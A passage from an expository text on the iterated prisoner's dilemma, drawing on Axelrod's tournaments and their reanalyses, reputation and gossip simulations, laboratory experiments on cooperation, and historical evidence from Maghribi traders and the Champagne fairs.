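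Axelrod's second tournament, reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), had 62 entries from people who knew the results of the first, and tit-for-tat won again. This time the entrants didn't know how long the games would last. The rules gave each round a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.9965. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair. They averaged 151 rounds, and the longest was 308.

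Tit-for-tat might not have won Axelrod's second tournament with different random numbers. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code of the entries working and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which came third in 1980, won 31 per cent. The field was also friendly, with programs cooperating in 75 per cent of their moves. Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants had read about tit-for-tat's success and designed their programs to resemble it or cooperate with it.

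### A program can't change its mind

Once submitted to a tournament, a program follows its rule even when departing from it would score higher. The program is therefore not a maximizer, though its author may be. In the terms of the reputation models, Axelrod's tournaments were contests between commitment types.

Everyone in the first tournament knew that round 200 was the last, so two maximizers would have defected from the start. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, cooperates in round 200 if its partner cooperated in round 199. A program that copied tit-for-tat for 199 rounds and then defected would have scored 602 instead of 600 against each of five other entries, and 598 instead of 600 against a copy of itself. If it had replaced tit-for-tat in the tournament, it would have won by a slightly larger margin.

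Two of the leading programs, which placed second and sixth, did defect at the end, though they started a round too early. Their scores against tit-for-tat fit defections in the last two rounds. Each got 3 points in each of the first 198 rounds, then 5 and 1, for a total of 600, the same as it would have earned by cooperating throughout. Tit-for-tat got 0 and 1 in the last two rounds and finished with 595.

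Those five points matter when the other opponents are cooperative too. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, took the scores from the first tournament, divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, and had the group winners meet in a final. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit-for-tat.) They tried all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, while the two programs that defected at the end won 30 and 25 per cent. The margins were tiny, often a single point, but the result means that tit-for-tat's victory depended on the format. Rapoport and colleagues also cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

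Winning a tournament also doesn't make a threat credible. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The other is supposed to retaliate. If she does, they take turns defecting on each other, and each averages about 0.75 a round on the scale used here. If she ignores the mistake, her partner copies her cooperation and both go back to earning 1 a round. With g = 1 and l = 1/2, a maximizer who expects her partner to keep playing tit-for-tat prefers to forgive him whenever δ is above 2/3. So at Axelrod's δ of 0.9965, tit-for-tat by both players is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one.

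### What happens when successful strategies spread?

Axelrod also used the second-round entries to run what Tesfatsion (2003), in *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*, calls an ecological tournament. Programs that scored well became more common in the next generation, and those that scored badly died out. Tit-for-tat ended with the largest share. This looks like better evidence than a single tournament, because a strategy that depends on exploiting weak opponents scores worse once they disappear.

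Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argues that cooperation succeeded in Axelrod's simulation because the limited set of strategies had changed the equilibria. In the full game with a fixed last round, every equilibrium consists of defection, but the restricted game had a range of equilibria in which everyone cooperated and none in which everyone defected. The set left out the strategies that would have undone cooperation by defecting just before everyone else did.

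In Nachbar's simulations that kept the equilibria of the finite game, cooperation eventually died out, but this could take a long time. Populations sometimes appeared to settle with a good deal of cooperation before it collapsed.

A small example shows how both things can happen. The game lasts ten rounds with g = l = 0.5, and each strategy's share grows in proportion to its score. At first almost everyone plays grim trigger, but one player in a thousand plays grim trigger for nine rounds and defects in the last.

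1. The usual strategy earns 10 against itself. The newcomer earns 10.5 against it, so its share grows by about 5 per cent per generation.
2. After about **140 generations** the newcomers make up half the population, and they go on to take it over. Cooperation now ends after round 9.
3. A strategy that defects from round 9 onwards can then invade in the same way, and after it one that defects from round 8. This continues until nobody cooperates at all.

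In a game of 200 rounds, the newcomer has an advantage of a quarter of one per cent and takes nearly 2,800 generations to make up half the population. Someone who stopped watching after 1,000 generations would conclude that cooperation was stable. The invasions follow the steps of backward induction, one round at a time, although no player reasons about the end of the game.

Evolution can also help cooperation get started. A lone tit-for-tat player among players who always defect loses l in the first round of each game and gains nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat does better than constant defection once its share of the population exceeds l/(n − 1 − g + l), where n is the number of rounds. With Axelrod's payoffs and 200 rounds, that share is about one in 400. A single newcomer may reach it by luck in a finite population, though never in an infinite one, and *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary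 stability in finite populations* shows that selection can favour a single reciprocator in a population of defectors. However, *Invasion dynamics of the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1995) finds that tit-for-tat's part in the evolution of cooperation is essential but transient.

### Mistakes and extortion

Axelrod's programs never made a move by accident. Accidents lower tit-for-tat's score, because when two copies play each other, one accidental defection starts alternating retaliation that only another accident can end. However rare accidents are, in a long enough game the two copies spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes. With Axelrod's payoffs, they average 0.625 on a scale where mutual defection is 0 and mutual cooperation is 1.

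Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1 per cent chance that any move would be reversed. Cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent of moves, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program came tenth. Its routines for escaping alternating retaliation and mutual defection had been of little use in the tournament without errors. The new winner cooperated slightly less than the average program. Knight and colleagues warn that the comparison is a little unfair, since many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had known there would be errors.

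In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described a more worrying kind of strategy. Its probability of cooperating depends only on the last round, yet a player using it can fix the ratio between the two players' long-run average payoffs. Here is an example for g = 1 and l = 1/2.

| What happened last round | Chance that the extortioner now cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 85% |
| Only the other player cooperated | 27% |
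| Only the extortioner cooperated | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% |

The extortioner averages three times the other player's payoff, whatever the other player does. A patient maximizer who can't change the extortioner's behaviour does best by cooperating in every round. She then averages 0.45 and the extortioner 1.36. Like the exploited player in the folk theorems, she keeps cooperating because she cares about future payoffs, but the extortioner gets most of the benefit.

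Extortion works only against players who give in. Tit-for-tat gives both players the same long-run average, so if the extortioner's average must also be three times the other player's, both must be 0. Two extortioners also get 0 against each other. When Knight and colleagues added a collection of strategies of Press and Dyson's type to Axelrod's field, their rankings varied widely. The winner was a generous strategy of this type, which often forgives defections, and tit-for-tat came fourth. The extortioner's demand is also a commitment. If the other player refuses to give in, a maximizer in the extortioner's position would want to offer better terms, but the program keeps enforcing the same ratio.

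The largest of these tournaments had 272 strategies, and none of Axelrod's original entries finished above 16th. Computer training had produced most of the top strategies. They cooperated with one another but defected more against weaker programs, apparently exploiting them. A maximizer with a good model of its opponents would be expected to behave in much the same way, cooperating with those who would punish defection and taking advantage of those who wouldn't.

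Programs can also help each other win. A 2004 tournament allowed multiple entries, and a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs. The programs recognized each other by their opening moves, and some then gave up points to raise the scores of others. The team took the first three places.

### Gossip that can lie

In all these tournaments, a program knows only what its present opponent has done to it. Hobbes and Hume expected reputation to have a greater effect, because people who had never met a cheat would also hear about him. Vanderschraaf simulated this with the Covenant Game, in which players can refuse to deal with each other. Gossip was the only source of information. He started from a model that Gaylord and D'Andria published in 1998.

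About 1,750 agents occupy 70 per cent of the cells in a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around. In each round, every agent faces a random direction. If the next cell is empty, the agent moves into it. If that cell holds an agent facing back, the two can make an agreement. An agent therefore has a partner in about one round in six. The payoffs are g = 1 and l = 2, and two agents who cheat each other lose 1 each.

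Half the agents are Humeans, who keep their agreements but refuse to deal with anyone on their blacklist. A Humean adds everyone who cheats her, and whenever she makes an agreement, she and her partner exchange lists. The other half are Fooles. In the original version, Fooles cheat everyone except people who have already cheated them, and they never lie. Cheaters' names spread quickly, and over 500 rounds the Humeans' average total climbs steadily while the Fooles' gradually falls.

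Vanderschraaf then made the Fooles slightly cleverer. They now cheat at random in a third of their dealings, and a Foole who cheats a Humean puts her name on his own blacklist and passes it on. The Fooles now do better than the Humeans throughout the 500 rounds.

Agents exchange lists only when they make an agreement, so a Humean who believes the slander refuses to deal with the victim and never hears her accusation. A liar who cheats only sometimes is easier to believe, because he looks like a Humean to the partners he treats well. Cheating sometimes is also profitable as long as others trust him. A Foole who meets a trusting Humean expects 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.33, and she expects 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0, whereas two Humeans would get 1 each. If everyone else were a Humean, honesty would earn the Foole more only if gossip lost him more than a quarter of his dealings.

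Vanderschraaf varied the numbers in further runs of 1,000 rounds. The table lists the original run of 500 rounds first, then the further runs in which 70 per cent of the grid was full.

| Share of Fooles | How often they cheat | Do they slander? | Who earns more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (original run) | Always | No | Humeans |
| 95% | Always | No | Fooles |
| 25% | 1/3 | Yes | Fooles at first, then Humeans |
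| 50% | 1/3 | Yes | Fooles |
| 50% | 2/3 | Yes | Fooles, by less |
| 50% | 3/4 | Yes | Fooles until about round 600, then Humeans by a little |
| 75% | 1/3 | Yes | Fooles, while Humeans lose more than they gain |
| 90% | 3/4 | Yes | Fooles, by a growing margin |

Even honest gossip doesn't protect the Humeans when 95 per cent of the population cheats. There are more than 1,600 Fooles, and a Humean has fewer than 200 meetings in 1,000 rounds, so she keeps running into cheats she has never heard of. She loses 2 each time, while a Foole who meets another Foole loses only 1. Slanderers who cheat a third of the time also seem to gain a larger advantage when the grid is emptier.

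A maximizer's best choice depends on the share of Fooles. One person's choice hardly affects a population of 1,750, so he can expect roughly the average payoff of whichever group he joins. If half the others are slanderers who cheat a third of the time, he should join them. If only a quarter are, honesty yields a higher total in the end, but the totals don't discount later rounds, so an impatient agent might still prefer the Fooles' early lead. Vanderschraaf's agents can't switch groups, so the runs don't show where a community would end up if its members could.

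The simulations also don't show how much of the damage comes from lying. Vanderschraaf introduced lying at the same time as he made the Fooles cheat less often, and he reports no run in which they cheat occasionally but tell the truth. Each graph also seems to come from a single run, though this is probably less of a problem than in Axelrod's tournament because each result averages over hundreds of agents.

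One simple community where people talk constantly and cheats still come out ahead is enough to show that Hobbes's and Hume's argument must also assume something about how reliable the talk is.

The simulations don't show how often real communities are like the grid. The Humeans believe every accusation, never ask who made it or why, and never give the accused a chance to answer. Nobody has kin, and nobody can choose to stay near partners who have treated him well. Vanderschraaf says that his experiments cover very little of the subject, and suggests adding forgiving strategies, more realistic movement, and people who join and leave. Some of these changes would probably help the Humeans, but unknown newcomers might well help the Fooles.

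## Laboratory experiments with people

Researchers were running repeated games with people before the prisoner's dilemma had a name. Unlike a tournament program, a person can drop a plan halfway through a game and may care about things that are not in the payoff table.

### A hundred rounds at RAND

In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, had two acquaintances play the same game 100 times. The players were the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams. The payoffs, which were in cents, favoured Williams.

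| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

The two men both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14, even though they knew which round was the last and backward induction therefore called for defection throughout. Constant mutual defection would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents, while constant mutual cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and one dollar. Alchian finished with 40 cents and Williams with 65. In the economist Barkley Rosser's account, reprinted by Econlib (2013), Williams, the mathematician, tried to cooperate first and Alchian was slow to respond. Their cooperation broke down just before the end.

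John Nash, whose equilibrium concept the game was meant to test, objected that the players were playing one long game, not 100 separate ones. He accepted that the only equilibrium of the long game was constant defection, but he thought 100 rounds were too many for anyone to reason backward through. He therefore expected people to play as if the game had no definite end, with a burst of aggression in the last rounds. He was more surprised by how much money the two players had wasted, and said he would have thought them more rational.

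An experiment with two players can't settle much. Nash's comment raises the separate questions of whether people respond to an uncertain future as the theory says and whether they learn backward induction if they play a finite game often enough.

### Games that might always continue

Early experiments with uncertain endings were discouraging. In a study Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan published in 1978, raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent raised cooperation in the first round only from 19 to 36 per cent. But the subjects played against a programmed opponent and had little chance to learn. Only the best scorer won a prize, so an extra point was worth little to most of them.

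In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles play each other for cash, with a new partner for each game. In half of the sessions, a die roll after every round decided whether the game went on. In the other half, the subjects knew the number of rounds, which Dal Bó set equal to the average length of the games with the die. The table shows how often subjects cooperated after three games of the same kind.

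| Length of the game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 9–10% | – | – |
| Exactly two rounds | 13% | 7% | – |
| Two on average (δ = 0.5) | 31% | 26% | 13% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| Four on average (δ = 0.75) | 46% | 41% | 35% |

People cooperated more when any round might be followed by another than when they knew which round would be the last, even though the expected number of rounds was the same. In the last round of games they knew would have four rounds, they cooperated about as rarely as in games with only one.

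Subjects also responded to a small change in payoffs. Dal Bó used two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, with g = 1.17 and g = 0.83. Under the condition δ ≥ g/(1+g), steady cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.54 in the first version and 0.45 in the second, so at δ = 0.5 it is an equilibrium only in the second. Both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds in the first version and 19 per cent in the second. The same change in payoffs produced no such increase when the game lasted a single round.

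Even so, most subjects defected in most rounds at δ = 0.5, and how often they cooperated depended on which games they had just played. Those who had played games with δ = 0.75 cooperated 38 per cent of the time, and those who had played single-round games 15 per cent. This makes sense if several equilibria are possible and people use recent experience to guess which one their partners expect.

### Why the threshold is not enough

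Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and about 157,000 choices. They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round with the payoffs of the 1978 experiment (g = l = 0.5).

| | δ ≈ 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ ≈ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to δ, which probably explains much of the disappointing early results. With practice, they learn to defect when δ is low and cooperate when it is high.

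By the fifteenth game, about 53 per cent of subjects opened with cooperation in treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 17 per cent where it couldn't. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an earlier experiment in which subjects played between 23 and 77 games each, Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that cooperation fell to low levels when it was not an equilibrium. Subjects therefore cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but even then nearly half of experienced players defect from the start.

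The threshold assumes that the other player is certain to reciprocate. A player who doubts this must also consider l, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Suppose a player thinks his partner follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Let n be the expected number of rounds, 1/(1−δ).

1. Playing grim trigger earns him pn − (1−p)l.
2. Always defecting earns him p(1+g).
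3. Grim trigger is at least as good if **p ≥ l/(n − 1 − g + l)**.

In a game of n rounds, tit-for-tat players needed the same share of the population to do better than constant defectors. The next table applies the formula to five of the pooled treatments. Cooperation could be an equilibrium in all five.

| δ | g | l | Share of cooperators needed | Subjects who cooperated first in the seventh game |
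|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1% | 87% |
| 0.95 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 11% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 22% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 23% | 44% |

Cooperation is common only when it is worthwhile for a player even if few of his possible partners cooperate. When more than half of them would have to be cooperators, people cooperate about as rarely as in a single-round game. In the fourth row, 30 per cent cooperated, more than the 22 per cent needed to make cooperation worthwhile. If those cooperators were playing grim trigger, the majority who defected lost money by defecting.

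Experience can make a group more or less cooperative. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that a subject is 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if his previous partner did so. He is also about 6 points more likely to do so after a game of 15 rounds than after one of 5, although the length of the last game is random and has no bearing on the next.

Most subjects' choices fit one of three strategies: always defect, grim trigger, or tit-for-tat. People therefore use punishment to support cooperation, though tit-for-tat's punishment is not always credible.

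### When everyone knows the last round

The 1982 reputation model of Kreps and colleagues attributes cooperation in finitely repeated games to each player's suspicion that the other might be a tit-for-tat player. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model by varying how much reason subjects had to suspect this. They ran four treatments in which each subject made 200 choices, with payoffs of 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection, 12 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector (g = 1.67, l = 1.33). As Embrey and colleagues describe the design, "Partners" played 20 games of ten rounds, each with one partner, while "Strangers" played 200 single-round games. The other two treatments were variants of Partners in which a subject might meet a computer playing tit-for-tat, with a probability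 of one half in one variant and one in a thousand in the other.

The subjects behaved much as the model predicts. They cooperated more when they could build a reputation, and more still when their partner was quite likely to be the computer. But Andreoni and Miller also found that the Strangers, who had no reputation to build, cooperated at a steady rate over the 200 rounds. They concluded that many people are altruistic by nature, and that players who suspect their partner is altruistic are often right.

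That makes the result hard to apply to maximizers. Subjects could profit by imitating altruists because some of the other subjects really were altruists. The number of altruists also seems to vary between experiments. In Dal Bó's single-round games, cooperation fell from 26 per cent in the first game to 5 per cent in the tenth, although the temptation to defect was smaller than in Andreoni and Miller's experiment.

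Researchers disagreed for decades about whether people learn to defect earlier with practice. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found in 1986 that subjects did, while Andreoni and Miller's subjects came to defect later. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed the raw data from five experiments with 340 subjects and added one of their own. They found two kinds of learning that work in opposite directions.

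Inexperienced players often switch between cooperation and defection. In every experiment, they gradually learned to use a threshold strategy instead, cooperating as long as the partner does until some planned round and defecting from then on. This removes many early defections, so at first cooperation may seem to last longer. But once a pair is using threshold strategies, the first defection comes earlier as the players gain experience, as backward induction implies. In long games, the move to threshold strategies can hide this trend for the whole experiment.

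A longer game makes cooperation more valuable, which lowers the share of cooperators a player needs. Length therefore matters less directly than in the common explanation, due to Nash, that people cooperate in long finite games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing an eight-round game with g = 3 and l = 2.83 with a four-round game with g = 1 and l = 1.42. The formula gives a needed share of about 41 per cent for both, and subjects opened with cooperation at similar rates in the two games.

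Embrey and colleagues' simulations, based on how their subjects learned, suggest that cooperation in favourable games would keep declining but might take a very long time to disappear. Andrew Mao and colleagues tested the long run directly in an experiment published in 2017, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games each over 20 consecutive weekdays. For several days the first defection came earlier and earlier in the games, as expected, but after about a week its timing stabilised.

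Mao and colleagues attribute this to the roughly 40 per cent of players they call resilient cooperators, who didn't defect pre-emptively even when they earned much less as a result. With so many of them around, a self-interested player who defected early would often lose several rounds of cooperation, so he had reason to wait. In Mao and colleagues' learning model, a large enough minority of resilient cooperators can hold off the unravelling permanently, and the self-interested majority then behaves much as the 1982 model predicts. Without that minority, the unravelling would continue.

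### Borrowers and chain stores

Other experiments built the odd type into the game. In a lending game that Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt published in 1988, one borrower met eight lenders in turn, and each lender knew what the borrower had done before. In a typical version, a lender gained 10 by refusing a loan, gained 40 if she lent and was repaid, and lost 100 if the borrower defaulted. An ordinary borrower got 60 by repaying and 150 by defaulting, but one borrower in three was an honest type, who got nothing by defaulting.

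This is the chain-store problem, except that the long-run player wants to be trusted rather than feared. A lender should lend only if she thinks repayment is at least 79 per cent likely. By the reasoning of Kreps and Wilson, when n lenders remain, including her, she should lend if the chance that the borrower is honest is above 0.79ⁿ. If that chance starts at one in three, the first four lenders should all lend. An ordinary borrower should repay the first three for certain, then default with growing probability.

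After many repetitions, the subjects behaved roughly as predicted, but with somewhat more trust. Camerer and Weigelt could explain most of the difference by supposing that lenders expected 17 per cent of ordinary borrowers to repay against their own interest. That raises the chance of meeting a borrower who acts honestly from 33 to about 45 per cent, which is enough for a fifth lender to lend with confidence.

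Threats worked in a similar way. Earlier laboratory markets had produced almost no predatory pricing. But in chain-store experiments that Yun Joo Jung, John Kagel and Dan Levin published in 1994, experienced players playing a weak chain regularly fought early entrants, though their play matched the equilibrium only loosely.

These experiments are good evidence that ordinary people can learn to imitate a type when everyone has been told that the type exists. Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people that a third of borrowers are honest. The extra 17 per cent shows that subjects already believed some borrowers would be honest, a belief that agents who knew one another to be maximizers would not hold.

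### Strangers and noisy signals

In theory, anonymous strangers can sustain cooperation by contagion, with each victim of a defection then defecting against others. John Duffy and Jack Ochs tested this with g = l = 1 and δ = 0.9, in groups of 6 or 14, small enough for contagion to support cooperation in equilibrium. In an early version of their paper, cited by Dal Bó, fixed pairs cooperated 55 per cent of the time, while subjects who changed partners every round cooperated only 6 per cent of the time. First-round cooperation among the strangers soon fell to about the level seen in single-round games.

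Information about partners increased cooperation, but less than keeping the same partner did. Cooperation rose significantly when subjects were told the average payoff from their partner's previous match, but not when they were told only the partner's last action.

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found more cooperation in groups of four, at g = l = 1/3 and δ = 0.95. Their subjects cooperated at least as much as fixed pairs would be expected to. But fear of contagion may not be the main reason. Camera and colleagues later estimated that about a third of their subjects' strategies were unconditional cooperation, which punishes nobody, and another third were grim trigger or tit-for-tat. At these payoffs, a fair number of people would cooperate even in a single encounter. Groups of 14 cooperated less.

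Noise reduces cooperation much less than anonymity does. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber ran games with δ = 7/8, and in most treatments each choice had a one-in-eight chance of being switched to its opposite. Players saw the altered choices but not the intended ones. They still cooperated about as much as Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect without noise, but they punished differently. Many waited for two or three defections in a row before retaliating, or were willing to return to cooperation afterwards. Such lenient or forgiving strategies made up about 47 per cent of play without errors and 74 per cent with them.

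Lenience keeps a pair from ending a good relationship over an accident. But a maximizer could exploit it by defecting now and then against a partner who always excuses the first offence. Lenience works well partly because most people don't fully exploit it.

Most subjects also began by cooperating when signals were private, a case that is difficult to analyse in theory. Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Guillaume Fréchette compared three versions of a game with g and l of about 0.36 and δ = 0.9. Late in the experiment, 65 per cent of subjects opened with cooperation when they could see each other's actions, 73 per cent when both saw the same signals, a tenth of which were wrong, and 61 per cent when each saw only his own signal about the other.

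Subjects also paid little attention to the possibility that partners would renegotiate a punishment. In a 2013 experiment by Embrey, Fréchette and Ennio Stacchetti, pairs chose effort levels and could discuss their plans. If the prospect of renegotiation had guided their choices, adding a medium effort level should have lowered the highest effort they could sustain from high to medium, but they rarely chose medium effort.

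### Why do people cooperate?

In games without a known end, most people seem to cooperate because it earns them more in the long run, as the theory predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens in which subjects could choose one action if the round was the last and another if it wasn't. Subjects defected more often in the last round, and few returned a partner's cooperation in it. Dreber and colleagues found that people who gave more money to a passive stranger cooperated more only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. When asked about their motives, most subjects said they wanted the most points in the long run.

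In *Facing the Grim Truth*, some people showed a persistent bias towards cooperation even though they were playing against robots and no other person benefited. Others defected after several rounds of cooperation, perhaps hoping to do so just before the game ended. Cognitive ability predicted how many mistakes people made, but other personal differences predicted the bias towards cooperation.

In single encounters and finite games, such people matter much more. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that some people always cooperate, some always defect, and some cooperate if they think the other player is likely enough to. Its model, in which people differ in their taste for cooperation, also predicts the benefit of starting with small stakes. Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would gain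 nothing from starting small because they would defect at any stakes.

Someone with a taste for cooperation is still a maximizer, but his utility includes more than money. He may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting his partner, in which case he is no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma. Experimenters control the money but have to guess the utilities, so people's cooperation in a ten-round game is weak evidence about agents whose utilities match the payoff table.

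The results for open-ended games carry over better. People respond to δ, g and l in the direction the theory predicts, and more strongly as they learn. Eugenio Proto and colleagues found that groups with high scores on an intelligence test learned to cooperate more than other groups when δ was high, but not when it was lower. However, Dal Bó and Fréchette find no robust effect of intelligence across the literature, and a maximizer couldn't work out which equilibrium his partner expects through better reasoning alone.

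The stakes in these experiments were also small. Dal Bó's subjects earned about $19 each and could gain at most 17.5 cents by defecting against a cooperator in a single round. No subject in any of these experiments could gain more from one defection than from all the cooperation that could follow it.

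## Evidence from trade, markets and states

Merchants, online sellers and governments face much larger temptations than experimenters can afford to offer. But their behaviour is harder to interpret, because reputation, law, family ties and conscience all restrain them at once, and undiscovered cheating leaves no record.

### Traders with weak courts

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants from the Maghreb, in north-west Africa, traded across the Muslim Mediterranean. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could steal the goods or lie about the sale price. Many of the traders' letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, kept old papers in a storeroom called the Geniza. Greif (1989) used these letters in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* to argue that the Maghribi traders kept their agents honest through a "coalition", in which an agent who cheated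 one merchant could expect to lose the business of the others too.

A merchant whom an agent has not cheated needs a reason to join a boycott of that agent. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, explains that nobody else will hire a known cheat, so he has less to lose than other agents and is more likely to cheat again. For example, suppose an agent can gain 10 by embezzling, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and in each round there is a 20 per cent chance that he loses his job through no fault of his own.

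1. A trusted agent whose job ends finds another at once. If he earns w per round more than he could elsewhere, his future work is worth 9w, and he stays honest if w is at least **1.11**.
2. A known cheat has no future after this job, which survives each round with probability 0.8. His future work is worth only 0.72w/(1 − 0.72), or about 2.57w, so he stays honest only if w is at least **3.89**.

Merchants who expect one another to boycott agents who cheat have a selfish reason to join the boycott. The reason is weaker if replacing an agent is expensive, since a merchant may then prefer to keep one who has cheated another merchant.

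Several letters describe this kind of pressure. When other traders heard that Abūn ben Sadaqa had embezzled a Maghribi elder's money, he complained that his correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters. He later cleared his name but won back few associates. After a merchant in Fustat accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed Yaḥyā money withheld it. Another agent, Khallūf ben Mūsā, sold a merchant's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the gain with the merchant, although he had no legal duty to and was planning to do less business with him.

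In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) reply that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They think the traders combined reputation with the courts, much as European merchants did, and relied on a loose network of trusted associates with no clear membership. In their reading, Abūn's accusers had spoken in a court of law. Greif answers that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered.

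Greif also counts lawsuits. Of the 745 documents in the main published collection, 29 are court documents, and at most six of those concern disputes with agents. Edwards and Ogilvie object that the Geniza would not contain records of cases in Muslim courts, which used Arabic script. But the Geniza contains many papers in Arabic script, and the traders' letters seldom mention such cases. Greif finds 13 cases about the estates of agents who died abroad, which the law required a court to settle. Six disputes is few by comparison, because each trader left only one estate but worked with many agents.

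Few lawsuits could mean that the courts were useless or that they deterred cheating so well nobody needed to sue, so Greif himself says the number of cases is a poor measure. The details of the cases are more informative. Jewish courts awarded neither damages nor interest on late payments, and one merchant waited about ten years before suing a partner who was avoiding him. Yaḥyā's accuser had already appealed to the court several times when he threatened to publicize Yaḥyā's conduct as far away as Jerusalem.

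Greif's comparison with Genoa also supports his account. Among the Maghribis, 71 per cent of regular traders worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21 per cent in twelfth-century Genoa. An agent with his own business has more to lose, because other traders can refuse to pay what they owe him, as they did with Yaḥyā. About 15 per cent of the content of the Maghribis' letters concerns other traders' behaviour, whereas a large archive of sixteenth-century Genoese letters contains no letter giving outsiders the details of a deal.

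The letters show fairly clearly that a trader's conduct towards one merchant affected how others treated him, but not that reputation would have been enough without the courts. Goldberg (2012), a book on the Geniza merchants, describes how they used both gossip and legal mechanisms, and Greif agrees that courts helped by making misconduct public. The traders also shared a religion, and many were related by blood or marriage, so a cheat could lose much more than business.

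Greif notes that in the few known lawsuits, the alleged cheating seems to have happened when it was unusually profitable. One partner had made a large profit trading with Byzantine merchants. Another agent, who was carrying a very large sum for his brother, hoped to become an alchemist and so had little use for a trader's reputation. Both cases fit the theory, but people are more likely to sue over large sums, so small betrayals may be missing from the record.

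### Judges who couldn't force anyone to pay

Gossip works less well among thousands of merchants from different countries. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, many such merchants met at the Champagne fairs, in what is now north-eastern France, to trade northern cloth for spices and luxuries from the south. A merchant from far away could promise to deliver goods later and then never return.

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, model how a judge with no power to compel payment could keep merchants honest. In their model, nobody meets the same partner twice or knows how a partner has behaved before. A victim also can't punish a cheat by starting the kind of contagion that Kandori and Ellison studied, because it would never reach the cheat's future partners. Without the judge, everyone therefore cheats, however patient they are. The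 judge can prevent this by keeping records.

1. Before trading, each merchant can pay a fee, Q, to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. If both have asked and neither has one, they trade honestly. Otherwise each tries to cheat the other, which amounts to not trading.
3. A victim can complain at a cost of C, but only if he asked about his partner beforehand.
4. The judge establishes what happened and awards damages. The cheat may refuse to pay, but the judge then records the debt, and nobody will trade honestly with him again.

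The damages must cost the cheat at least g, or cheating would still be profitable. They must also be worth at least C to the victim, or he wouldn't complain. But they can't cost the cheat more than the value of his future trade, (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ), or he would refuse to pay.

Milgrom and colleagues give an example with g = 6 and δ = 0.9 in which all these conditions just hold. A query costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, leaving each merchant 2/3 per round, so his future trade is worth 9 × 2/3 = 6. Damages of 6 cancel the cheat's gain, and he is just willing to pay them to keep his future trade. Half of this is lost in the transfer, so the victim receives 3, which just covers the cost of his complaint.

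If everyone could learn of every breach for free, honesty would require a δ of only 6/7, or about 0.857, and the merchants would keep the whole profit of 1 per round. The cost of investigating disputes doesn't reduce their profits in equilibrium, because nobody cheats, but the cost of queries does, because the merchants pay it in every round.

Checking a partner's record helps to deter him from cheating other people, but a merchant has little selfish reason to pay for the check. The rule that only merchants who have checked may complain gives him one, since his partner will cheat him if he hasn't checked. Milgrom and colleagues also show that the system can survive some attempts by a judge to extort bribes from honest merchants.

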